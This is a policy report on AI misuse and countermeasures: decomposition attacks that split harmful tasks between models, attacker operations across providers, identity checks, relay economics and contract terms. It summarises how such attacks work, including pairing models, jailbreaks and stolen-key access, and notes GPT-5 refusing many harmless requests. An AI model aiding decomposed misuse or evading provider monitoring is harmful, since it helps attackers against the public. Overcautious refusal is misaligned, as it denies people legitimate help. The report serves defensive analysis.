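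### Two safe models can be unsafe together

Developers usually test models for misuse one at a time. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that this is inadequate, because people can misuse two models in combination even when each is safe alone.

Researchers tested two models on 300 tasks that each called for a working program with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, refused and scored zero. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded 2% of the time. Together the two models succeeded 43% of the time. When the researchers divided the tasks but gave every part to Llama, it succeeded only 3% of the time, so the improvement came from adding Claude.

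Claude gave only harmless answers, and nobody tricked it into breaking its rules. Better refusal training wouldn't have blocked this route unless it also made Claude refuse harmless requests.

Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, went from about 25% alone to 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while Llama 2 13B reached only 4%. The weaker model apparently has to be capable enough to use the help. The figures are rough because Claude wrote the tasks and GPT-4, rather than security experts, graded the results. But grading errors probably can't explain a jump from 3% to 43%, and the researchers found similar effects with hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets.

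### What the 2025 benchmark adds

In earlier tests, an open-weight model could often do the task alone, or the closed model didn't refuse it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) introduces 50 multiple-choice biology questions written to avoid both problems. Claude models refused the questions, and weak models mostly got them wrong. Three stronger models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, agreed on the answers, which the paper treats as correct.

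The score is the share of questions answered correctly, so refusals count as wrong answers. When the researchers asked GPT-5 directly, it scored 1%. The best jailbreak they tried, a prompt designed to trick a model into answering, raised the score to 19%. Combining GPT-5 with a small open-weight model that scored close to chance on its own raised it to 45%, or 51% with an improved method. GPT-5 still refused about half of the harmless-looking requests it received.

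Combinations had less of an advantage against models that refused less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65% when asked directly, 82% in combination and 89% with the best jailbreaks.

The researchers then repeated the test with four open-weight models that were near the frontier at the time. Kimi K2's score on its own is calculated here from its gain with Gemini.

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Gain | With Gemini 2.5 | Gain |
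|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.12 |

All four models scored between 0.71 and 0.78 with GPT-5, so their gains differ mainly because their scores without it differed. This is why GPT-5 appears to have helped Llama a great deal and Qwen3 not at all. Brown and colleagues explain that Llama and Kimi started lower partly because they refused some questions. Training Llama to stop refusing might have raised its score without GPT-5. Its gain of 0.37 therefore combines knowledge that GPT-5 supplied with knowledge that Llama already had but didn't output, and the table doesn't show how much came from each. A version of Llama with its refusals removed would have been a better baseline.

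Qwen3-235B's gain of zero is also uncertain, with a margin of error of 0.06 either way. Its starting score may have been inflated because a Qwen3 model was used to help determine which answers counted as correct. It still had room to improve, since it gained 0.12 with Gemini.

These scores are for choosing the right answer from a list, which is much easier than doing laboratory work, so they are not the probability that someone could make a biological weapon. The gains were smaller on a set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions in the first place.

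All these models are now old. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones and often don't refuse, so combining models probably matters most for capabilities that only the newest closed models have. Brown and colleagues point out that a closed service could still help someone who has an equally good open-weight model, because it may run faster or come with better tools.

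### Operations that used more than one provider

Attackers were using several providers by early 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described two operations, apparently from China, that had used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another US lab. By October, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) called the use of several models a growing trend.

In one case in the October report, two providers had each detected part of an actor's activity. OpenAI shut down a covert influence operation, which it called A2Z, in 2024. The next year, Anthropic publicly reported an influence operation that used Claude, and the report allowed OpenAI to link that operation to the same actor. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took this to suggest that the actor was using both companies' tools. The actor may instead have moved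 to Claude after losing ChatGPT, but in either case OpenAI's ban hadn't stopped it from using AI.

Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a clearer case of simultaneous use, in which a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The attacker used models from at least two commercial providers, which Amazon doesn't name. One model did most of the planning and tool-building, and another helped when the attacker got stuck inside a victim's network.

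AWS found the operation because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server. AWS doesn't say whether either model provider had noticed anything, and gives no sign that the attacker turned to the second model because the first had refused. The break-ins relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and the attacker usually moved on when a target had better defences.

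OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another case, in which ChatGPT did refuse to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The request came in mid-October 2025 from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

The user's other reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models on local machines, but OpenAI couldn't confirm them. Another model may have helped with the campaign against Takaichi, or the staff may have planned it themselves. OpenAI banned the account and found matching posts online, most of which got almost no engagement. It learned how the campaign had continued after the refusal only because the user came back and described it.

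These cases show that refusals and bans by one company don't necessarily end an operation, but none clearly shows an attacker dividing a task between models as in the experiments. That kind of misuse would also be the hardest to find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one distillation case. Attackers may have found the safeguards too strong, but Anthropic would also have had little reason to count it as misuse if someone used Fable only for the harmless-looking part of a job. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that Anthropic can't see what people do with other companies' models.

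### Testing models together

Jones and colleagues want developers to test combinations of models, and to keep testing after release, because a new model from another company can change the results. Testing every pair isn't practical, since 20 closed models and 20 open-weight models make 400 pairs. A developer could reasonably test its own model with the few strongest open-weight models, including versions that no longer refuse harmful requests.

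It is less clear how the developer should respond to a bad result. GPT-5 already refused about half of the harmless-looking requests in the 2025 study, and a model that refused more of them would be worse for students and researchers. The tests are probably more useful for deciding who should get access to a model, or how long to keep it restricted, than for fixing the model.

### Following the user along the chain

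A provider is more likely to recognise a divided job if it looks at a user's history. Brown and colleagues measured detectors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A standard safety filter that checked one request at a time scored 0.60 on divided jobs, and 0.76 after training on examples of them. Another model improved from 0.71 to 0.86 when it was given the most suspicious requests from each user's history. Attackers could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in harmless requests.

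This only works if the provider knows which requests come from the same person. Even with one provider, one person can open several accounts. In a pipeline, hundreds of customers may share the operator's account, so the account's history mixes their requests together.

An end-user identifier would help with this. The operator gives each customer a code and attaches it to their requests, without passing on a name. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had an optional field for the code in their APIs. If one customer misbehaves, the provider can ask the operator to block that person instead of suspending everyone who uses the product. But the operator assigns the codes, so a dishonest operator can invent a new one for every request.

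Detection also conflicts with privacy. Two providers can compare records on a customer only if the operator gives both the same code for that customer, but a shared code would also let them combine the person's medical, legal and work questions into one profile. Operators have a commercial objection too, because the codes reveal how many customers a product has and how much each one uses it, which is valuable to a provider that sells a competing product.

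As a reasonable compromise, the operator could use a different code with each provider and keep the list that connects the codes. A provider that sees something serious can warn the operator, who can then check the rest of the job. For this to work, operators would need a duty to keep logs for a limited time and respond to warnings.

Rules could also bar operators from automatically sending a refused request to a model with weaker safeguards. If this applied to every subject, it would bring back the mistaken refusals that operators were trying to avoid. A narrower rule for subjects such as weapons and working exploits would not affect the insurance handler, but it could still be expensive for a small company if it required human review.

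Protecting the API keys is the easiest duty to justify. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys for several providers, then used similar methods against about 30 other AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. An operator that holds keys for several providers is an attractive target because one theft gives access to all of them.

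These duties apply only to businesses that serve other people. An attacker who runs an agent on their own machine won't keep logs for a provider or act on its warnings.

### Sharing warnings between providers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon already share some technical details of attacks with industry partners. The A2Z case shows why this is useful, but OpenAI made the connection there from a public report, and a private warning might have arrived sooner.

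Comparing hashes of prompts, as CNAS proposes for distillation, would probably detect few jobs divided among several models, because the parts may have no wording in common. Comparing email addresses, payment details and the attacker's servers is more promising. In one case, OpenAI found that the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

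Account details are less useful for identifying an attacker who uses someone else's account. Anthropic reports that in spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The attacker's agents checked findings from different AI models. Their traffic was mixed with that of the keys' real owners, so a warning based only on the account would have pointed to the owners.

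Sharing warnings can also harm innocent people. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the suspicious activity it sees, such as translating text or modifying code, could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. If every provider automatically copied one company's ban, a mistake could cut someone off from all the leading models, and they might never see the evidence against them.

Besides the legal uncertainty about sharing customer data, competing providers that agree on whom to refuse may be running an unlawful boycott, even if they mean well. Large providers could also use a shared blacklist against an aggregator that makes it easy for customers to switch. Limiting the exchange to evidence of serious abuse would reduce both risks, especially if each company did its own investigation and offered an appeal. The exchange would also need to include smaller providers and companies that host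 open-weight models, or attackers could move to them.

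## Identity checks by model providers

A ban or warning is of little use if the user can open a new account under another name the next day. To prevent that, a provider has to find out who its customers are. Banks have done this for decades under laws against money laundering, and they call it know-your-customer, or KYC.

### How banks do it, and how AI providers compare

Bank KYC has six steps, which continue for as long as the customer has an account.

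| Step | What a bank does | What Anthropic and OpenAI do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Asks for a name, address and date of birth | Anthropic asks everyone for a name, email address and phone number |
| Verify | Checks those details against documents or official records | Both do this for some customers |
| Find the real owner | Finds out who owns or controls a company, commonly anyone with 25% or more | Both check business details, but neither lists shareholders among the information to prepare |
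| Rate the risk | Examines riskier customers more closely | Both do this, mainly in their programmes for sensitive work |
| Monitor | Looks for transactions that don't fit the customer | Both look for misuse in requests and answers |
| Report | Tells the authorities about suspicious activity, as the law requires | Both publish selected cases and share some details with partners, mostly by choice |

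The biggest gaps are in ownership and reporting. A registration number shows only that a company exists, so a shell company with genuine papers could get past Anthropic's ownership rule. A government agency can connect reports from many banks about one person. AI companies have no general duty to file such reports, so connections like the one in the A2Z case depend on what the companies choose to publish or share.

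### Photo IDs and selfies

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian calls it the first major consumer AI platform to check identity this thoroughly. The request can appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine checks, but Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that the company didn't specify which uses trigger it. Keeping the triggers secret makes them harder to avoid, but honest users can't tell why they were asked for ID.

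Anthropic accepts only physical documents, not photocopies, scans or digital IDs. The live selfie is supposed to show that the person holding the document is its owner. But Qian reports that AI tools can produce fake IDs and deepfakes good enough to pass remote checks.

Anthropic's new privacy policy, which took effect on July 8, covers ID scans, selfies and a template of the user's facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the ID checks applied to a small number of people whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Used this way, an ID check can help someone whom an automated system has wrongly suspected. Anthropic has since added checks on businesses, which must provide a legal name, address and registration number along with the ID of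 the person applying.

OpenAI's checks began with organisations in April 2025, when it started requiring businesses to pass one before using some advanced models through its API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block. OpenAI may also compare a company's details with business or tax records and screen it for risk. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had.

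The limit of one account per person is probably the part of these rules that helps most against relays, because without it one willing person could verify a whole pool of accounts.

In October 2026, Russian passport holders complained that Anthropic had suspended them after ID checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a paying subscriber with a four-year New Zealand visa who reported losing access immediately after submitting a Russian passport. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason, and its published rules don't exclude Russian citizens.

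A passport is poor evidence for a rule about location. Checking passports could exclude a Russian in Auckland, who is in a supported country, and admit a New Zealander in Moscow, who isn't. A passport would have been more useful for the US government's order of June 2026, which depended on nationality.

### Programmes for cybersecurity and biology

The most thorough checks are for customers who want fewer safeguards. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its programme for security work from one level of access to three (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

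The evidence it wants depends on the level of access. For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity, describe their work and declare that they have certain security measures in place. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, which covers offensive testing, the target is two weeks, and applicants also have to show a professional record. An established testing firm can point to an accreditation or to credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs all of the following:

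- A business registration at least one year old.
- Public information about its testing services.
- At least two testers with offensive security certificates.
- A redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A testing firm's credentials are much harder to fake than an ordinary identity. A relay can pay a stranger to hold up a passport, but would struggle to find a year-old testing firm with qualified staff and real clients. Some other requirements are weaker. For example, organisations only have to declare that they run background checks and use company-controlled devices.

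Anthropic also considers whom the work is ultimately for. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on or repurpose them. It also weighs the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the customer to give access. These checks most resemble a bank's search for the real owner. If a company relies on outside testers, the testing firm is supposed to submit its own application, so Anthropic can check the people who will use the model.

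OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced authorised testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Approval covers a particular organisation and workspace or project. OpenAI forbids customers to resell the access, relay it or build it into products for outsiders.

Individuals also need a physical security key, a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy to a phone or computer. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that OpenAI checks a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. The key keeps out someone who has only stolen a password, but its owner can still lend it out or enter someone else's requests.

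OpenAI's checks have also failed at least once. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after finding a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI didn't explain the fault, but removing access suggests that it may have approved people without checking them properly.

In biology, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, organisations must describe themselves and their planned uses so that the company can tell credible laboratories from applicants with no scientific need. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that a more specialised model requires separate approval and that a subscription alone isn't enough. It also describes a way for academic laboratories at US universities to apply separately.

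In September 2026, Anthropic said it had set up a biology programme with the US government and expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, describes the programme as invite-only. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen the biology filters, so each programme only has to assess one kind of work.

Legitimate need is probably harder to judge in biology than in cybersecurity, where a tester can show permission from the system's owner. A scientist studying a virus has no owner to ask, although many institutions have a committee that reviews risky experiments.

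### How much identity checks cost a relay

Besides telling the provider who someone is, an identity check makes each account more expensive for a relay. The following model is only illustrative, but it gives an idea of how much this matters. A relay makes a profit on an account when

pQ > c + f

Here p is what the relay charges per dollar of usage at list prices, and Q is the list-price value of the usage it delivers before the provider closes the account. An identity that will pass the check costs c, and the subscription costs f.

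Suppose the relay charges $0.14 per dollar of usage, a typical price, and pays $200 for a monthly plan and $30 for an identity. The $30 is a stand-in, from about the top of the reported price range for a black-market iris scan. Someone who must show an ID and take a live selfie may charge more. At these prices, the relay has to deliver about $1,640 of usage to break even, or about $2,140 if the identity costs $100. More than tripling the price of an identity raises the break-even point by only 30%, because the subscription costs so much more.

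Now suppose that an account normally delivers $3,000 of usage at a steady rate before Anthropic closes it.

| Case | Usage delivered | Relay's income | Relay's cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity costs $30 | $3,000 | $420 | $230 | $190 profit |
| Identity costs $100 | $3,000 | $420 | $300 | $120 profit |
| Identity costs $30, closure twice as fast | $1,500 | $210 | $230 | $20 loss |

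Closing accounts twice as fast has the same effect on the break-even point as raising the price of an identity from $30 to $260. But to close accounts faster, Anthropic may have to act on weaker evidence, and it would then mistakenly close more accounts belonging to honest customers.

The relay could also raise its prices. If accounts lasted half as long, it would have to charge a little over 15 cents per dollar of usage, still about 85% below the official price. To eliminate the discount, Anthropic would have to close each account before it had delivered $230 of usage. Some customers might pay more than the official price, because they can't buy from Anthropic directly.

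Identity checks are much more effective against accounts that otherwise cost almost nothing to open. A relay that needs a $30 identity to collect $5 of free credit loses money on every account. A relay that uses a stolen card pays little or nothing for the subscription, and its break-even point rises from about $210 of usage to $710 if the price of an identity rises from $30 to $100. A provider could therefore get much of the benefit of identity checks by asking for ID before it gives out free credit.

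The model leaves out staff, phone numbers and any income from selling customers' logs. If logs brought in another 6 cents per dollar of usage, the relay in the starting case would break even at $1,150. The model also assumes an account lasts at most one month. If it lasted three, the relay would pay for three months of subscription but only one identity, so the price of the identity would matter even less.

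### Connecting accounts that belong to one person

Identity checks can also help a provider recognise a job that someone has divided among several accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if the provider can't connect the accounts, monitoring based on memory of past requests can't reliably stop such jobs without blocking too many honest requests.

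Identity verification can show a provider that two accounts belong to the same person, so it can review their histories together and ban both. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between identities, or a cost for creating new ones, as possible remedies, but acknowledge that stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy. To recognise a returning user, the provider or its verification company has to keep something to compare, such as a document number or a face template.

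Identity checks don't link accounts that belong to different people. If a relay hires 20 strangers to open accounts, the provider sees 20 genuine identities with no apparent relationship. The checks make the accounts more expensive, but the provider can't learn from them that one operator controls all 20.

### Who is behind a verified customer

Even a perfect identity check tells the provider only who passed it. Someone else may write the requests or receive the answers.

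In the Mythos Preview leak, a forum group used the login of a contractor's worker. The worker would have passed an ID check, being a real person with legitimate access. Asking for a new selfie at each login might have stopped the group if the worker wasn't helping them, but it wouldn't stop a worker from entering a friend's questions.

Selective checks also miss people who should be easy to catch. In the acknowledgements to her article on relays, Qian says she still uses Claude in mainland China without triggering the ID check.

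Banks have a similar problem with money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. A bank can often see where the money goes next, and in many countries the police can prosecute the mule. An AI provider can read a customer's whole request, so it learns more from a request than a bank does from a payment, but it can't see what happens to the answer. Someone who passes a face check for another person's Claude account risks little from Anthropic beyond a ban.

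Providers can learn more by comparing how customers use an account with what they said about themselves, as banks routinely do. If a one-person consultancy sends requests day and night about dozens of unrelated projects, the provider has a reason to ask questions. OpenAI already asks some businesses about their activities or intended use, and it could compare their answers with how they use their accounts. But a busy software agent can look much like a shared account, so providers should ask customers about unusual traffic before banning them.

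### Costs to honest users

ID checks connect a person's legal name to a record of what they asked. If the records leaked or a court ordered their release, they could endanger someone who uses Claude to discuss an illness or write about their government. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on verification data and that Persona, the company that runs its checks, holds the images instead of Anthropic. Users therefore have to trust another company with them. According to SC Media, users have criticised Persona's data retention and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. A leaked face scan is also worse than a leaked password because users can't change their faces.

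OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse expired IDs, and Anthropic also refuses temporary paper ones, so a refugee or someone waiting for a new passport could lose access. Anthropic offers a help form to people who can't complete the check. OpenAI accepts residence permits and work authorisation cards, which should help some migrants, but OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions.

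Small developers have a harder time recovering from a verification mistake than large companies do. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone had used their ID to verify a personal account and then couldn't verify their business, which needed the newest models. The advice was to use a different ID or wait 90 days. A large company can ask another employee to verify the account, and a relay can hire another stranger, but a developer who works alone may have to wait.

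### Whether to check everyone

The case for identity checks is strongest in programmes that relax safeguards, because the provider has to rely more on knowing its customers. These programmes have far fewer users than ordinary products, so it is practical to examine an applicant's work as well as their passport. Applicants also get fewer restrictions in return for the inconvenience.

Checking everyone would be a much larger burden. Biometric Update, citing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in April 2025 that about 800 million people used the company's systems. If OpenAI had checked them all and wrongly rejected 1%, it would have shut out about 8 million people. Most of them would have wanted help with ordinary tasks that are safe no matter who asks.

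The main objection to checking only the high-risk tiers is that relays and distillers mostly use ordinary accounts. The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba used almost 25,000 of them. Buying an identity for each at $100 would have cost about $2.5 million. Alibaba could easily afford that, but it would be much harder to find 25,000 people willing to show their faces, and the price would probably rise as volunteers ran out. Universal checks would therefore make large campaigns slower and more conspicuous.

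That benefit doesn't seem large enough to justify collecting everyone's ID. A provider can get part of the benefit by checking accounts when they become more useful to a relay, such as when they claim free credit or suddenly start sending as much traffic as a whole company. Anthropic and OpenAI already do something like this by checking selected users and requiring verification for certain features. It would be fairer if they also told people why they had to verify and had a person review mistaken rejections.

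For ordinary accounts, a provider could also let customers leave a refundable deposit instead of showing an ID. If the provider kept a $100 deposit when it closed an account for reselling, the relay would lose as much as if it had bought a $100 identity, and honest customers wouldn't have to hand over a face scan. A deposit would still be hard on students and on developers in poorer countries, who might prefer to show a passport.

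## Contract terms that follow a model downstream

Identity checks cover only the provider's own customers. If a customer builds Claude into a product, thousands of people Anthropic never checked may use it, and Anthropic can control their use mainly through a chain of contracts.

A downstream-use clause is a contract term that limits what a customer, and the customer's own customers, may do with a model. Suppose a bookkeeper uses an accounting program that runs on Claude. The company that makes the program accepts Anthropic's rules and puts matching ones in its contract with her accounting firm, and the firm puts them in its rules for staff. If both companies do this, the restrictions reach her.

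### Where the chain breaks

A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. If the bookkeeper uses Claude for something forbidden, Anthropic can't sue her for breach of contract. It has to pursue the software company instead. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must cover Anthropic's losses if an outsider sues over a user's violation. The software company can then pursue the accounting firm, and the firm can discipline the bookkeeper.

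This works only if each company wrote the clause into its own contract, can be found, and has money. A shell company set up to resell access may meet none of these conditions. Even an honest company might leave the clause out. Anthropic's terms expressly require customers to warn their users that Claude can get facts wrong, but they don't expressly require customers to make those users accept the Usage Policy.

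A model's answers can pass beyond the chain of contracts even more easily than access can. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) points out that people post answers online, where a competitor can collect them without agreeing to any terms. If SenseTime did buy relay users' conversations from a data vendor, as Anthropic alleges, it could argue that it never promised Anthropic anything about those conversations. The vendor might be able to argue the same. Anthropic would have a clear contract claim only against whoever held the original accounts, which may have been in false names.

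A provider can require its customers to name it as a beneficiary in their contracts with their own users, so that it can enforce those contracts directly. Apple requires this of developers who sell apps through its store. It wouldn't help against someone who buys a model's answers from a stranger, because that buyer hasn't signed anything.

### How the providers' terms compare

The table compares Anthropic's commercial terms with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement and Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API.

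| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | Only with Anthropic's express approval | No reselling or leasing accounts; no trading in API keys | No sublicensing, and no product that works much like the API itself |
| Unsupported regions | Customers and their users must follow Anthropic's list | OpenAI keeps a separate list and may block those who offer access elsewhere | Customers may offer apps only in listed regions |
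| End users | Must follow the same policies as the customer | The customer answers for them and must not permit violations | The customer must require them to follow the terms |
| Training competing models | Forbidden without approval, as is helping others do it | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Forbidden |
| Checking on customers | They must answer reasonable questions about their identity and use | They must keep their account details accurate | Google may open and use a customer's app to check it |
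| Suspension | On reasonable belief that a customer or user broke the rules | For violations; OpenAI may ask the customer to remove an individual user first | Without notice, on reasonable belief of a violation |
| Disputes | Arbitration, but either side may ask a court for an injunction | Arbitration | California courts |

All three companies let customers build products on their models, so they have to distinguish a product from resale. Google distinguishes them by what the product does, so it allows the accounting program but not a relay that forwards whatever its customers send. Anthropic relies on its own approval, which is more flexible but leaves the maker of a simple chat app less sure whether the app counts as resale. An earlier version of Anthropic's clause banned competing products without mentioning resale.

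OpenAI's *Business Terms* make two narrow exceptions to the training ban. Customers may use OpenAI's outputs to train models that sort or classify data, as long as they don't distribute those models, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models.

None of this amounts to a bank-style inspection. Anthropic can ask questions, but its commercial terms give it no right to examine a customer's records, so a dishonest customer can lie. The audit clause in OpenAI's agreement covers OpenAI rather than its customers, and has OpenAI give them reports on its own security.

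OpenAI also gives customers a financial reason to watch their users. It promises to protect API customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but under its *Service Terms*, a customer loses that protection if its end users disable or ignore the relevant safety features. This should matter to a software company with lawyers and a reputation, but a relay that expects to lose its accounts within weeks has no reason to care.

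The companies differ most in how much money they could recover. Anthropic's terms limit either side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. If a reseller opened accounts only to use up free credit, it paid no fees, so on a literal reading it would owe Anthropic nothing, though a court or arbitrator might refuse to apply the limit to fraud. OpenAI's terms have a similar limit, but it doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, and OpenAI can claim lost profits from a customer that trades in API keys or trains a competing model.

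### The same models on a cloud platform

A customer who gets a model through a cloud company may face different rules from one who buys directly from the developer. For Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) required customers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their users comply. A customer that required compliance in its user contracts and followed up on complaints could meet that standard even if some users misbehaved. Under Anthropic's current direct terms, a violation by any user is grounds for suspension, however hard the customer tried to prevent it.

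Anthropic also received less evidence, because it got usage data, such as volume, but not the requests or answers. Its terms for Claude on AWS were similar, except that AWS would also notify Anthropic if someone submitted harmful content. The newer retention rules for its strongest models keep more of the evidence, though the cloud companies hold some of it. Anthropic did have its own agreement with these customers, so it could ask them questions and hold them to its policy.

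OpenAI's models on Azure come under Microsoft's customer agreement instead, so Microsoft could say that its own terms governed the Pentagon's access. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from the lawsuit described below, sets out the main rules. Customers control their end users' access and are responsible for any violations. They may not rent, lend or sublicense the service, or use it to offer hosting to others.

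Microsoft's code of conduct goes further than the direct terms of OpenAI or Anthropic by requiring customers who build on its AI services to take measures to detect fraud, both when their users open accounts and during use. This modest know-your-customer duty falls on the intermediary, which is best placed to carry it out, but its value depends on whether Microsoft checks that customers comply.

### Whether the terms would hold up in court

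Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that many of these terms would be hard to enforce. They point out that copyright binds even people who never signed a contract, but AI companies probably have no copyright in their models' answers, because no human wrote them. Anthropic and OpenAI even assign customers whatever rights they have in the answers. They also doubt that the weights can be copyrighted, since weights are functional numbers rather than a creative work.

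That leaves contracts, which are a matter of state law in the United States. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to copyright under another name. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim against Google on this ground, brought by Genius, a song-lyrics website whose terms forbade copying. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so its contract would have given it control over text that belonged to others. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on training with a model's answers raises almost exactly the same problem.

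Courts disagree about whether to enforce terms like these. A Chicago appeals court has enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database, and Henderson and Lemley expect AI companies to do better before judges who follow that ruling. In California, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that X couldn't use its terms to stop a company from copying public posts. California law governs Anthropic's commercial terms for most customers outside Europe, although an arbitrator would normally decide any dispute.

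Bans on training competing models are more vulnerable to legal challenge than bans on harmful uses, because they most resemble copyright and also look anticompetitive. Bans on harmful uses govern what someone does with a model's answer. A rule against impersonating real people, for instance, protects privacy and reputation instead of controlling copying.

A paying customer who uses Claude's answers to train a rival model probably doesn't break the main federal hacking statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access to a computer system doesn't violate that statute merely by using the access for a forbidden purpose.

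AI companies also have reasons not to sue. They trained their models on websites whose terms increasingly forbid this, and a ruling that such terms are binding could harm them far more than one distiller does. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to ban than leave it to companies. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

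### Suspension needs no court

A company that keeps its weights private can delete a user's account at any time, even if a court would not enforce its terms. This is the best reply to Henderson and Lemley, and they largely concede it. Anthropic's terms also say that it owes a suspended customer nothing for the resulting losses. The terms may therefore be most useful as a defence against customers who sue over losing access. But a business that Anthropic suspends by mistake could lose its main product for a week and have no claim.

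The argument about ownership also seems weaker against resale bans than against training bans. Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies sell much beyond access to the computers that produce the answers, but a relay resells that access. A ban on reselling it restricts the use of machines that the provider or its cloud company owns, and requires no claim over the answers.

Contract terms also influence people who never go to court. Large companies tend to obey them to avoid a long dispute, even one they would probably win. Fear of a dispute can also deter good-faith safety researchers, and Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened some who published unwelcome results.

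However, a provider might still want to go to court against distillers that have already collected their data and relays that quickly replace lost accounts. Microsoft's experience gives some idea of what a court can do.

### Microsoft's lawsuit over hijacked accounts

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, accusing them of taking part in a scheme to reach OpenAI's models on Azure with stolen API keys. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected keys that customers had accidentally exposed, then sold access along with instructions for bypassing the safeguards. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities. In the complaint, Microsoft says the main activity took place from July through September 2024 and that there were thousands of harmful images.

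By February 2025, Microsoft had identified four of the defendants it accused of building or running the service. They appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The remaining defendants included users, three of whom had apparently gained access without making any forbidden images. Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid interfering with a possible prosecution.

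Microsoft brought these claims:

- Hacking, for entering its computers with stolen credentials.
- Circumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, for bypassing the keys that protect its copyrighted software and for supplying tools to do so.
- Trademark violations, because hidden data in the images named Microsoft as their source.
- Racketeering, for running an organised fraud.
- Trespass to its computers and interference with its customers' contracts, both under Virginia law.

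Microsoft does not claim breach of contract, although it quotes its customer agreement and code of conduct at length. The defendants had used other people's accounts, so it would have been hard to show that they had agreed to the terms. The contracts matter mainly to the interference claim, in which Microsoft argues that the group drained funds from paying customers' accounts.

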